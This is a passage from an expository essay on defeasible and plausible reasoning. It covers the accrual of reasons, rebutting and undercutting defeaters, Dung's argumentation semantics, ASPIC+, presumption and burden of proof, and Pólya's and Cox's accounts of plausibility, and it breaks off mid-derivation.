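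The certainty-factor formula would give 0.96 for two independent witnesses each rated at 0.80, which is slightly too high. Albert and Bill reported different sightings, so one could be right and the other wrong. Brown and Smith are either both right or both wrong, but the formula still counts cases where only one is right in favour of the conclusion.

Suppose we know that the ferry ran, that it had an even chance of calling, and that the ratings are chances of being right. Each independent islander rated 0.6 then multiplies the odds against a call by 1.5, while the timetable, rated 0.7, multiplies the odds in favour by about 2.33. Two islanders don't quite outweigh the timetable, since 1.5² is 2.25, but three do, since 1.5³ is about 3.4.

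### Pollock's denial that reasons accrue

Accrual is the gain in support, if any, when separate arguments favour the same conclusion. Pollock doubts that reasons for belief accrue. He accepts that hearing a claim from two people may be better than hearing it from one, but he thinks we then have a single new reason, based on how often a claim is true when two people assert it. That frequency depends on whether people in the community speak independently or, for example, confirm each other's statements mainly when they have made them up.

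A count of rumours shows how much this matters. Suppose Brown and Smith each repeat 40 out of 100 true rumours and 10 out of 100 false ones. A rumour that either man repeats is then true four times out of five. How often a rumour is true when both repeat it depends on which rumours they have in common:

| How the two men behave | True rumours both repeat | False rumours both repeat | Chance that a shared rumour is true |
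|---|---|---|---|
| They speak independently | 16 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Smith repeats whatever Brown says | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| They mostly back up each other's inventions | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |

In all three cases, the maximum gives 0.80 and the certainty-factor formula gives 0.96. No formula that uses only the two men's individual ratings can fit all three cases, because those ratings are the same in each. This is a problem for *An Approach to Characterize Graded Entailment of Arguments through a Label-based Framework* (2019), which calculates the strength of a shared conclusion by combining the strengths of the arguments for it.

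Pollock is therefore right that we can't compute the joint support from the separate strengths. But he goes on to say that when there are two separate undefeated arguments, the conclusion gets the strength of the stronger one, which doesn't follow. If we know that each man is right four times out of five but not how they influence each other, 0.80 is no more neutral than 0.94. In the table, 0.80 is the right value when Smith just repeats what Brown says.

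Verheij (1999), in *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation*, replies that Pollock's community of fabricators is an exception. We can normally assume that different arguments for a conclusion make it more plausible, and withdraw that assumption when we learn that the speakers are colluding. This seems the better policy for witnesses who have had no chance to confer, since people rarely invent the same story by accident.

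Verheij's main example is less effective against Pollock. John has committed a robbery, but a judge decides not to punish him because it is his first offence. The judge would decide the same way if John had only injured someone. If John has done both, the judge might punish him after all, because the two reasons for punishment together outweigh a reason that defeats each of them singly. But these are reasons for action, and Pollock denies accrual for reasons for belief while granting that something like it seems to hold for reasons for action.

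### Heat and rain

Even reasons for action don't always strengthen each other. In Prakken's example, heat is a reason not to go jogging, and so is rain. But for some runners the combination is less unpleasant than either alone, and a runner might enjoy it enough to make it a reason to go. Suppose such a runner gives heat a weight of 0.7 and rain 0.6 as reasons to stay at home. On a hot, wet day, the maximum gives 0.7 for staying at home and the certainty-factor formula gives 0.88, although he should go out. Both rules fail because adding an argument on the same side can never lower the result.

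Prakken concludes that any account of accrual should satisfy three principles:

1. A combination of reasons is sometimes weaker than the reasons in it.
2. When the combination applies, its members no longer count separately.
3. Flawed reasons do not enter the combination.

Without the second principle, the runner could ignore the first and justify staying in by appealing to the rain alone, even though he knows that it is also hot. Pollock's theory has a counterpart for inferences from frequencies. If we learn that claims two people share are true less often than claims one person makes, that knowledge defeats the inference from either person's word alone. So Pollock can reach the right verdict on the fabricators, but only by setting aside the two separate arguments to which his maximum would apply.

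The third principle requires us to test reasons before we combine them. Prakken illustrates it with a Dutch bill to impose minimum sentences on repeat offenders. Its supporters claimed that it would reduce crime, answer a public demand and underline social norms. Its opponents replied that it would strain relations between judges and legislators, and force judges to be too severe in minor cases. If we just count arguments, the supporters win three to two. But if critics show that the bill would not reduce crime and that answering the public demand would not be good, only one argument in favour is left, and the opponents win two to one.

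*On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) shows that a simple form of accrual, in which separate arguments for a conclusion are combined by counting them, can fit within Dung's widely used theory of argumentation. Some had thought that theory incompatible with accrual. Prakken also uses counting, but only for ease of illustration. Counting is reasonable only if the arguments are about equally strong and don't interact. Otherwise we have to judge each combination on its merits, and ten arguments have 1,023 possible combinations.

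Pieces of evidence that each support a conclusion can support it less strongly together. Suppose each witness at a police line-up picks out the suspect half the time if he is guilty and one time in ten if he is innocent. One line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only man with a beard, and then each witness picks him nine times in ten whether he is guilty or not. If the odds of guilt are even beforehand, one identification raises the probability of guilt to 0.82, and three in agreement raise it to 0.94, but ten in agreement raise it to only 0.56. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all pick out a guilty man only about once in a thousand times, so if all ten agree, the line-up was probably biased.

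*Too good to be true* (2016) found the same effect with a much rarer bias. When only one line-up in ten thousand was biased, the probability of guilt was highest with five unanimous witnesses, and it was lower with ten than with three.

### Checking that lines of evidence are independent

Two good witnesses will often agree because they both saw what happened, so agreement is not itself a sign of dependence. To judge whether they are independent, we need to ask whether the same thing would have misled them both if the claim were false.

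It helps to first trace each argument back to the observations it rests on. The three arguments about Dullnia are less separate than they look if the expert merely inferred from the drought that the crop was failing, because his opinion then adds little to the weather reports. Witnesses who talk to each other beforehand cause a similar problem. In one of Prakken's examples, four people testify to the same thing, but two of them, Andy and Derek, have conferred. Prakken first excludes both, then considers readmitting them because the other two, Bob and Carl, independently said the same. Their conferring may still weaken the combined testimony.

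Arguments from different data may still share an assumption. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), a report on investigations of suspected medical misconduct, warns that investigators may settle on a theory too early and then interpret ambiguous evidence to fit it. If they suspect a nurse and judge ten ambiguous deaths suspicious because she was on duty, all ten judgments depend on the suspicion they are supposed to support, even though the deaths are separate events. One check is to suppose the shared assumption is false and see which arguments still hold. Another is to have the deaths classified by someone who doesn't know whom the investigators suspect.

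When two papers share authors, their arguments may not be independent, because people tend to reuse their data and assumptions. Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that if we could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one of their beliefs alone. A second paper that only repeats its authors' earlier argument therefore adds no support. It does add support if the same authors run a new experiment that could have refuted their conclusion and report the result honestly.

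Many sources fall between an echo and an independent witness. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that a novice should not simply count the experts on each side. Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle Goldman relied on about non-independent opinions is generally true. People who follow an expert's lead may still check what he says. Suppose Smith hears the news from Brown and passes it on unless he finds it to be false. He always passes it on if it is true, and catches the mistake half the time if it is false. His agreement is then twice as likely if the news is true, so it raises the odds from 4:1 to 8:1. That is a probability of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for an echo and 0.94 for an independent witness.

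## Defeaters, presumptions and the burden of proof

A defeater is a discovery that can oblige us to withdraw a conclusion. Suppose we believe some news because Smith reported it. If we learn that Smith merely repeats whatever Brown tells him, that is a defeater because we lose a reason to think the news true, though we gain no reason to think it false. An eyewitness report that contradicts Smith is also a defeater, but it is evidence against the news itself.

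### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Pollock built his theory of defeasible reasoning on what he calls prima facie reasons, which create a presumption in favour of a conclusion without guaranteeing it. If an object looks red, for example, that is a prima facie reason to believe it is red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the idea to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who argued in the 1950s that a person may presume something is red if it looks red to them.

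Suppose P is a prima facie reason for Q. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, distinguishes two kinds of defeater:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that Q is false.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were, without being a reason to think that Q is false.

Suppose an object looks red, and we conclude that it is red. If a reliable colour meter shows that the object is green, we have a rebutting defeater. If we find that a red lamp is shining on the object, and that red light can make things of other colours look red, we have an undercutting defeater. Red things look red under a red lamp too, so the lamp gives us no reason to think the object isn't red.

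A calculation shows the difference. Suppose 30 per cent of the parts on a factory belt are red and the rest are white. In ordinary light, 95 per cent of the red parts look red, and so do 5 per cent of the white ones. A part that looks red then has a probability of 0.285/0.32, or about 0.89, of being red. Under the red lamp every part looks red, so a part's appearance is no evidence of its colour, and the probability stays at 0.30. It is below one half only because most of the parts are white. If 70 per cent were red, it would be 0.70.

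A rebutting defeater may lower the probability less than an undercutting one does. Suppose there is no red lamp, but an inspector who is right nine times out of ten says that a red-looking part is white. The probability that the part is red falls from 0.89 to about 0.48, which is still higher than the 0.30 that results from learning about the lamp. The two defeaters also differ in their effect on other evidence. If the part came from a box marked "red", the lamp gives no reason to distrust the label, but the inspector's opinion counts against both the label and the part's appearance.

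Undercutting can also be partial. A weaker lamp that made only one in three white parts look red would leave the probability at about 0.55. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, in his work on reasons for action, calls facts that weaken a reason "attenuators" and treats completely disabling a reason as the extreme case.

Rescher's system handles the two kinds of defeater at different steps. When the engineer contradicts the harbour pilot, the index of "the ferry ran" stays at 0.8, and we have to resolve the conflict between their claims. If we learn instead that the pilot was abroad that Monday, we have to lower his rating on the subject, which lowers the index.

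### Attacks on attacks

A defeater can itself have a defeater. In an example from Pollock's essay *Defeasible Reasoning*, we have seen many swans, all of them white, and conclude that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells us that some are not, which is a rebutting defeater for our conclusion. Then Simon, whom we trust, tells us that Herbert is incompetent, which is an undercutting defeater for the inference from Herbert's word. Once we discount what Herbert said, we can again believe that all swans are white.

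Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives a general method for such cases. It ignores the content of the arguments and uses only a list of which arguments attack which. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if the set attacks every argument that attacks it. We can then build up a set of accepted arguments in stages:

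1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Add every argument whose attackers are all under attack from arguments already accepted.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

With finitely many arguments, this always ends in a single set, called the grounded extension. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, repeats an example about a man called Ralph:

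- A: Ralph is going fishing, because it is Sunday.
- B: He is not going fishing, because it is Mother's Day and he will be visiting his parents.
- C: He can't visit his parents, because it is a leap year and they always go away in the spring of a leap year.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so we accept it in the first step. The only argument that attacks A is B, and C attacks B, so we add A in the second step. We can't add B, because no accepted argument attacks C. The grounded extension is therefore {A, C}, and we conclude that Ralph is going fishing. If F(S) is the set of arguments acceptable with respect to a set S, the steps are

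F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C}, F({A, C}) = {A, C}.

Now suppose Ralph's parents have cancelled their trip, which gives us an argument D that attacks C. Nothing attacks D, so we accept it. We then accept B, because D attacks C, which is B's only attacker. A is therefore no longer acceptable. Adding an argument has removed a conclusion, as we should expect in defeasible reasoning.

Sometimes the method accepts no arguments at all. Pollock imagines that we are in a windowless room when Jones comes in and says that it is raining. Smith then comes in and says that it isn't, and we think them equally reliable. Each argument attacks the other, so we can't accept either in the first step, and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that don't attack one another and can counter every attack from outside. Here there are two, one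 containing Jones's argument and the other containing Smith's. Pollock thinks it would be irrational to choose between them at random, and that we should have no belief about whether it is raining.

Others have replied that it is often better to do something than nothing. Pollock agrees that someone with two equally good picnic sites should just pick one. But a doctor whose evidence is tied between two diseases shouldn't treat one at random, because the wrong treatment could do more harm than leaving the patient alone. He concludes that we should first record that the evidence is tied, then decide what to do by considering the harm each option could do.

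An argument that is tied with another can still block a third. Suppose Brown says that a bridge is open, Smith says that Brown is a liar, and Jones and Smith each say that the other is a liar. We have no better reason to believe Smith than Jones, so we don't accept Smith's accusation against Brown. But we can't dismiss it either, so Dung's method doesn't let us accept Brown's report. Caminada marks such arguments "undecided" rather than "in" or "out". If we had a good independent reason to think Smith a liar, his accusation would be out, and we could accept Brown's report.

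Dung bases his method on the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his example, two negotiators from hostile countries each blame the other's government for blocking talks by refusing to recognise theirs. Then one of them calls the other's government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange ends there, the accuser wins. But the accusation may be false, and it stands only because nobody has answered it. Under this method, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to reject an argument, so the results are only as reliable as the search for objections.

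Restoring an argument by defeating its attacker can also make us too confident in it. Suppose Ralph always goes fishing on a free Sunday, but there is only a 60 per cent chance that his parents are away. Then the chance that he will go fishing is also 60 per cent. By Dung's method we would accept A, the argument that he will go fishing, just as we would if its attacker B had never come up. Caminada notes that restoring arguments this way can cause problems. Weydert (2014), in *A Plausibility Semantics for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, argues that we should be able to connect such diagrams of attacks to the logical content of the arguments.

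### Using strength to decide which attacks succeed

ASPIC+ is a framework that represents the internal structure of arguments. *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (2017) describes it as widely used. An ASPIC+ argument starts from premises and applies rules to them. Strict rules guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible rules only create a presumption in favour of them. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) explains that the premises are either axioms, which nobody may dispute, or ordinary premises, which are open to challenge.

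Consider the argument that the ferry ran on Monday, that a ferry that runs on a Monday usually calls at the island, and that it therefore called. There are three ways to attack it:

- **Undermining** attacks an ordinary premise, for example with evidence that the ferry never left the harbour.
- **Rebutting** attacks the conclusion of a defeasible rule, for example with an islander's memory that the ferry did not call.
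- **Undercutting** attacks the use of a defeasible rule, for example by pointing out that there was a storm and the timetable is no guide in storms.

A conclusion that follows by a strict rule can't be rebutted. For example, if the ferry called at the island, it follows strictly that some vessel reached the island. Someone with evidence that no vessel did can't attack that inference, but can reverse the rule and argue that the ferry did not call. ASPIC+ requires strict rules to be reversible in this way.

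*Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) explains that we can ignore some attacks if we can compare the strength of arguments. An undermining or rebutting attack generally fails if the attacking argument is weaker than the part it attacks. Successful attacks are called defeats, and we apply Dung's method only to them. When the islander's memory conflicts with the ferry argument, only the stronger argument's attack succeeds, so we reach the same conclusions about the island as when we dropped the least plausible claim. If the arguments are equally strong, both attacks succeed and we accept neither argument.

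An undercutting attack normally succeeds however weak it is, on the grounds that a storm, for example, is an exception to the timetable and doesn't compete with it. But this seems to make defeat too easy, because even a vague rumour of a storm is then enough to defeat a well-supported argument, unless someone attacks the rumour.

We also need a way to compare arguments that use several rules. A weakest-link comparison considers everything uncertain in each argument, while a last-link comparison considers only the final defeasible rules. Suppose that by law people over 65 travel free on a ferry, but under a company rule passengers with bicycles pay. A passenger with a bicycle looks as if he might be over 65. A last-link comparison favours free travel, because the law outranks the company rule when both apply. A weakest-link comparison may favour payment, because it also considers our uncertainty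 about his age, and therefore about whether the law applies to him.

ASPIC+ also has "elitist" and "democratic" ways of comparing two sets of grades. When all the grades can be ranked against each other, the elitist method compares the lowest grade in each set and the democratic method compares the highest. If one argument uses rules graded 0.3 and 0.8, and another uses rules graded 0.5 and 0.6, the second ranks higher under the elitist method and the first ranks higher under the democratic method.

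Combining these choices gives four ways of ranking arguments. *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) found that none of them always agrees with prioritised default logic, in which we apply the strongest available rule first. The elitist weakest-link comparison can't rank one argument above another when they share their weakest step. Suppose a blurred photograph suggests, with a grade of 0.3, that a ship was a mail steamer. Mail steamers usually sailed on Mondays (0.5) but usually stayed in port in fog (0.7), and we want to know what the ship did on a foggy Monday. The arguments tie because both have a lowest grade of 0.3. But both fail if the photograph is misleading, so we should compare their other steps and prefer the argument from fog.

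Another question is where the strengths of the rules come from. People usually let a more specific rule override a more general one, as when we apply the rule about nautiluses to Nancy instead of the rule about cephalopods. In *Presumption and the Practices of Tentative Cognition*, Rescher explains that, other things being equal, a larger body of claims has more room for error. The philosopher Robert Koons calls this plausible in his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

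It can't be the whole explanation, however, because a specific rule can be right to prevail even if it has a much worse record. Suppose the ferry has made 1,000 trips. It called at the island on all 990 trips in good weather, but on only four of the ten in storms. The rule that it calls is right 99.4 per cent of the time, while the rule that it doesn't call in a storm is right 60 per cent of the time. On a stormy day we should still expect it not to call, because the trips in good weather are no longer relevant, but ranking the rules by their overall records would favour the rule that it calls.

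### The argument from expert opinion

Many everyday arguments follow familiar patterns, which argumentation theorists call schemes. Walton describes them as forms of argument that seem to be neither deductive nor inductive. With Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, he gives a scheme for arguments from expert opinion:

1. E is an expert in a field that includes the claim A.
2. E says that A is true.
3. So A is true.

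The conclusion is only a presumption, since experts can be wrong. The scheme comes with six critical questions for testing it. Suppose an engineer says that a crack in the ferry's rudder is harmless. The table gives an example of a bad answer to each question and relates it to the three kinds of attack.

| Question | A bad answer | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| How good an expert is she? | She failed her qualifying exams. | Undermining |
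| Is the claim within her field? | She works only on engines. | Undermining |
| What exactly did she say? | She said only that the crack was small. | Undermining |
| Is she personally trustworthy? | The ferry's owner bribed her. | Undercutting |
| Do other experts agree? | Two others say the crack is dangerous. | Rebutting |
| Does she have evidence? | She never inspected the rudder. | Undercutting |

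Disagreement from other experts is the only bad answer that gives us a reason to think the crack dangerous; the others just remove a reason to think it harmless. If a relevant question has not been answered yet, we should suspend the conclusion without rejecting it. The person who relied on the engineer can restore the argument by answering the question, for instance by producing the engineer's inspection report.

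When a critic questions an appeal to an expert, it is sensible to divide the burden of proof between the two sides. Someone who cites an engineer, for example, should be able to say what her field is, what she said and what she based it on, because these facts are part of the case for relying on her. If the critic always had to supply the answers, people could cite experts they knew nothing about. But a critic who suggests that the engineer is dishonest should have some ground for suspicion. If asking a question were always enough to suspend the conclusion, a critic could block any appeal to an expert by asking one question after another.

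Laypeople can find it hard to tell how good an expert is. Rescher suggests relying on second-order elites. The first-order elite are the people whose expertise the public rates most highly, and the second-order elite are those whom the first-order elite rate most highly. He holds that anyone whom recognised experts regard as an expert deserves to be seen as one. Koons objects that second-order elites can be wrong too, and asks why we should stop at the second order. If the public admired astrologers, the second-order elite would be the astrologers whom other astrologers admired. The method helps only if the public can already recognise some real experts.

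### What earns a presumption and what removes it

A presumption stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, so whoever denies it bears the burden of proof. The burden of proof is the duty to supply reasons, and it falls on the side that loses if no one gives any.

In *Dialectics*, Rescher studies these ideas through formal disputation, the rule-governed debates of medieval universities. Johnson and Blair think that his discussion of presumption and the burden of proof would be enough to make the book worth studying. A proponent defends a thesis and an opponent challenges it, using three basic moves. Only the proponent can make a categorical assertion, which says that something is so. Only the opponent can make a cautious assertion, which says that something is so for all the proponent has shown. Either can make a provisoed assertion, which says that one thing is usually so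 if another is. For example:

1. The proponent asserts that the ferry called at the island on Monday.
2. The opponent replies that, for all the proponent has shown, it did not.
3. The proponent says that the ferry usually calls if it runs on a Monday, and that it ran.
4. The opponent says that it usually doesn't call in a storm, and that there was a storm for all the proponent has shown.

The opponent has the easier task, since he can suggest a storm without ever showing that there was one. If the proponent proves that the weather was calm, the opponent can suggest engine trouble, then a strike, then a blocked pier. No proponent can rule out every exception, so the debate needs presumptions. If we presume that conditions were normal, the opponent has to give a reason to believe there was a storm before the suggestion counts against the thesis.

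John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, met a similar problem when he tried to describe everyday actions to computers. Nobody can list everything that might prevent an action from succeeding. McCarthy wanted a program to confirm a few essential conditions and then presume that the action will succeed. He also proposed a general presumption that a situation contains only the oddities we have reason to believe are there.

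According to Rescher, a claim's plausibility entitles us to presume it, so we may presume that things are as we see or remember them, or as a credible witness describes them. Either kind of defeater can remove a presumption. We may learn something at least as plausible that conflicts with the claim, or that its source is unreliable in this case. The mere possibility of error does not remove it. Walton repeats an example in which a driver called Tidmarsh stops for petrol because his gauge shows the tank is nearly empty. He hasn't tested the gauge, but he has no reason to think it is broken, and he remembers last filling the tank a long time ago.

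Some presumptions are instead based on which mistake would be worse. A criminal court presumes that a defendant is innocent mainly because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one, not because most defendants are innocent. The court uses the presumption to decide the case when the evidence falls short, so we can't treat it as a sign that the defendant probably didn't do it. Rescher's plausibility index doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be, so it can't explain this kind of presumption by itself.

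The law also divides the burden of proof within a single case. In 1949, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that certain conditions, such as fraud or duress, can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the standard definition of a contract is met. Making someone who sues over a broken contract disprove every such condition in advance would be impractical, so it makes more sense for the other side to raise the one that applies.

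Who has the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose a man says that he returned a library book, but the library has no record of the return. On the same evidence, he owes nothing if the library has to show that he kept the book, but must pay if he has to show that he returned it.

The missing record may itself be evidence. Suppose there was an even chance, before anyone checked, that the borrower had returned the book. The absence of a record lowers that probability to about 0.01 if the library records 99 of every 100 returns, but only to about 0.23 if it records 70. In an example from the computer scientist Robert C. Moore, someone infers that he has no sister because he would know if he had one. This is a good argument because people nearly always know such things. Whether a lack of evidence counts against a claim depends on how likely we would be to have the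 evidence if the claim were true, and we can ask this before deciding who has the burden of proof.

### Rescher's practical justification

Rescher defends presumption mainly on the grounds that it is useful. According to *Presumption and the Practices of Tentative Cognition*, presumption is virtually indispensable in inquiry and communication. Someone who never trusts a stranger's directions will never be misled by them, but may stay lost longer. In his 1982 talk, Rescher cited William James's distinction between seeking truth and avoiding error. He worried that courses in critical thinking put too much weight on avoiding error and would produce students unwilling to take risks in pursuit of the truth.

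This supports having some presumptions but doesn't establish which ones. Rescher justifies particular presumptions by their results, an approach he calls retrovalidation. Koons finds most of the book persuasive but has several objections, three of which concern this justification and the theory of knowledge that Rescher builds on presumption.

Rescher admits that this looks circular, as it did for simplicity and uniformity. He replies that the circle is not vicious, since a claim that begins as a presumption may later acquire the status of a truth. Koons objects that new evidence changes only our justification for believing the claim. Rescher could easily restate his reply in those terms, but we would still have used the presumptions to get the evidence.

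We presume that most things don't change much while we aren't looking. Pollock argues that we could not have learned this from experience. To confirm it by observation, we would have to see a chair, look away, and find the same chair unchanged. But we recognise it as the same chair partly by its shape, colour and position, so we would already be assuming that these hadn't changed. He concludes that the presumption must be a basic part of our reasoning, though experience can refine it.

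Still, a circular test can provide some evidence if it could have failed. Someone who relies on his memory for faces may find that people he thinks he recognises keep denying that they have met him. Although he uses memory to keep track of these failures, they give him a reason to trust his memory less. By contrast, an oracle can say that it is reliable whether or not it is. Rescher's method can therefore expose some bad presumptions, but we can't use it to answer a sceptic who doubts all of them at once, or to detect an error that affects every source in the same way.

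Rescher also answers the charge of circularity by saying that the justification is practical, not theoretical. Koons seems right to object that this is a false contrast, since a belief about what works needs evidence too, and truth should matter more, if anything, when a practical decision depends on it.

Rescher treats the preference for simple theories purely as a rule of procedure, arguing that simpler theories are easier to teach, learn and use. Koons replies that the preference could also be an assumption about nature. Ease of use is a good reason to use a theory, but it isn't always a reason to believe it. For example, engineers design bridges with Newton's mechanics because it is simple and accurate enough, although they know it isn't exactly true.

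Foundationalists hold that some beliefs, called basic beliefs, are justified without support from other beliefs, and that the rest depend on these. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Rescher identifies an approach based on presumption with coherentism, and contrasts it with a foundationalism whose basic truths are immediate and certain. Koons objects that this confuses the question of whether there are basic beliefs with the question of whether they are certain. Chisholm, for example, was a foundationalist who held that we only presume our basic beliefs to be true. On his view, someone who sees a red object is justified in believing that it is red unless there is a defeater, without first having to show that the belief fits with others.

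Rescher holds that we should accept presumptions if they cohere with one another and with experience. Chisholm's example shows that other views are also possible. Rescher's rules for grading claims are closer to Chisholm's view than to coherentism, because claims get their grades from their sources, and their fit with other claims matters only when there is a conflict. A foundationalist who accepted Chisholm's view could use the same rules unchanged.

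## How confirmed predictions raise plausibility, and whether plausibility must be probability

Rescher's rules grade a claim by the sources that vouch for it. We can also judge a claim by working out what else would be true if the claim were true, and then checking whether it is. Pólya (1954), in *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, thought mathematics was in several respects the best subject for studying this kind of reasoning. Its questions are simple and clear enough for us to notice how each piece of evidence affects our confidence in a guess.

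### A guess about polyhedra

One of Pólya's chapters concerns polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Suppose we count the faces (F), corners (V) and edges (E) of a few of them:

| Solid | F | V | E | F + V | E + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Triangular prism | 5 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Square pyramid | 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Icosahedron (twenty triangles) | 20 | 12 | 30 | 32 | 32 |

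In each case F + V = E + 2. Leonhard Euler noticed this in 1750, before he could prove it.

The four solids aren't equally good evidence. A cube is a kind of prism, so once it has passed we would expect the triangular prism to pass too, even if the formula failed for many other solids. The icosahedron is a more severe test because it is so different. Checking more prisms adds no evidence, because simple algebra shows that the formula holds for all of them. If the base has n sides, the prism has n + 2 faces, 2n corners and 3n edges, so both sides of the equation are 3n + 2.

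A picture frame made of four bars with triangular cross-sections has 12 faces, 12 corners and 24 edges. Here F + V is 24 but E + 2 is 26, so the formula doesn't hold for all polyhedra. Mathematicians eventually proved that it holds for convex polyhedra, which have no holes or dents.

*Is it plausible* (2012), a mathematician's essay on such guesses, lists analogies, computations and special cases among the usual kinds of evidence. According to the essay, such evidence sometimes gives us only a hint that a statement might be true and sometimes a firm belief, and it can also mislead us.

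### Pólya's patterns

Pólya described several patterns in the way such evidence works. Three of them are:

- **A confirmed consequence.** If A implies B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible.
- **A surprising consequence.** If B was very improbable in itself, A becomes very much more credible. If B was quite probable anyway, A becomes only a little more credible.
- **The fall of a possible ground.** If A implies B, and A turns out to be false, B becomes less credible.

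The first pattern resembles the fallacy of affirming the consequent, in which someone infers A from "A implies B" and B, but Pólya concludes only that A is more credible than before. The picture frame illustrates the third pattern. If the formula had held for all polyhedra, it would have held for convex ones, so the frame removed one possible reason for believing the formula about convex polyhedra. It did not refute that formula, which is true for a different reason.

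Analogy works less directly. A polygon has as many corners as sides, which may encourage us to look for a similarly simple rule about solids. In Pólya's pattern, A becomes more credible if it is analogous to B and B is true. One way to justify this is to suppose that some general principle might imply both. Say the principle has probability 0.1, and that without it A and B would each have probability 0.3, independently. Learning that B is true then raises the probability of A from 0.37 to 0.49. If no such principle is possible, learning that B is true does not change the probability of A.

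### Deriving the patterns from Bayes' rule

The first two patterns follow from the definition of conditional probability, which is also the basis of Bayes' rule:

P(A given B) = P(A and B)/P(B).

If A implies B, then "A and B" is true exactly when A is, so

P(A given B) = P(A)/P(B).

In Jaynes's example, A is "it will start to rain by ten o'clock" and B is "the sky will cloud over before ten". Suppose P(A) is 0.2. Clouds raise the probability of rain more when they were less expected. In a place where most mornings are cloudy and P(B) is 0.8, they raise it only to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In a place where P(B) is 0.25, they raise it to 0.2/0.25, or 0.8.

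A similar calculation gives the third pattern. If A implies B, then

P(B given not-A) = (P(B) − P(A))/(1 − P(A)).

If we learn that it won't rain, the probability of clouds falls from 0.8 to 0.75 in the cloudy place, and from 0.25 to about 0.06 in the other. The drop is larger in the second place because rain was the main reason to expect clouds there, but not in the cloudy place.

The formula also shows that Pólya's first pattern works only if B was in doubt, because if P(B) is already 1, dividing by it changes nothing. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau give the example of trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam. If the trains run every fifteen minutes every day, seeing them do so today is no evidence that today is Monday. Wagenmakers and Gronau wonder whether such cases ever arise in mathematics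 and say they have found none, but examples are easy to find. Every conjecture about numbers implies that 7 is prime, since 7 is prime whether or not the conjecture is true, so checking that 7 is prime supports none of them.

Jaynes adds a weaker pattern in which A doesn't imply B but makes it more plausible. He thinks the policeman outside the jeweller's shop reasons this way, since a burglary makes a mask more likely without guaranteeing one. Bayes' rule in its usual form covers this case:

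P(A given B) = P(A) × P(B given A)/P(B).

If B is more probable given A than it was before, A becomes more probable given B, and by the same factor.

### The direction and size of the change

Pólya held that reasonable people agree about the direction in which such evidence should move them but not about how far. The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose two mathematicians both give a conjecture a probability of 0.2, and both see that it implies B. The first thinks B is likely anyway, at 0.8, and the second thinks it unlikely, at 0.25. When someone proves B, correctly applying the formula raises the first mathematician's probability for the conjecture to 0.25 and the second's to 0.8.

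They agree about the direction because they agree that A implies B. Without such a strict connection, people can disagree about the direction too. One detective may believe that guilty suspects are usually calmer than innocent ones, while another believes the opposite. A suspect's calm manner would then make the first detective more suspicious and the second less so.

Rescher's rules have no counterpart to the first pattern. If A entails B, his consequence condition requires B to be at least as plausible as A. If B's plausibility index drops to 0.3, A's can be no higher than 0.3, but if B's rises from 0.5 to 0.9, A's can stay the same. A failed prediction therefore counts against a claim, but a successful one doesn't count for it unless we treat the success as a new source.

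### Cox's argument

Pólya thought that no theory of plausible reasoning could match deductive logic in clarity or win the same agreement. Jaynes believed that an argument published by Richard Cox in 1946 could supply such a theory. Jaynes asks us to design an imaginary robot that reasons plausibly, and argues that a few requirements force it to use probability.

Write (A|C) for the degree of plausibility of A given the information C. The main premises of the argument, with the mathematical conditions made explicit, are:

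1. **Degrees are real numbers.** For any information C that doesn't contradict itself, (A|C) is a single number, and more plausible claims have higher numbers.
2. **The degree of a conjunction depends on two others.** To judge whether the ferry ran and called at the island, we can first judge whether it ran, then judge whether it called if it ran. In general, (A and B|C) = F[(A|B and C), (B|C)] for some fixed rule F.
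3. **F is continuous and strictly increasing.** If either of the two degrees rises and the other is unchanged, the conjunction becomes more plausible, unless the unchanged one marks something impossible. Tiny changes in the degrees never cause a jump.
4. **The degree of a claim fixes the degree of its denial.** There is a rule S such that (not-A|C) = S[(A|C)].
5. **Equivalent routes agree.** If we can work out the same degree in two ways, we must get the same answer.

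The second premise uses a conditional degree because the separate degrees of A and B don't determine the degree of "A and B". Suppose "the coin will land heads" and "the coin will land tails" are equally plausible. Joining the first claim to itself gives a claim that may well be true, but joining it to the second gives a contradiction, even though the separate degrees are the same in both cases.

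The fifth premise does most of the mathematical work. Suppose we want the degree of "A and B and C" given D. Let x = (A|B and C and D), y = (B|C and D) and z = (C|D). We can first combine B with C, which gives F(y, z), and then add A. Or we can first combine A with B, which gives F(x, y), and then add C. The results must match:

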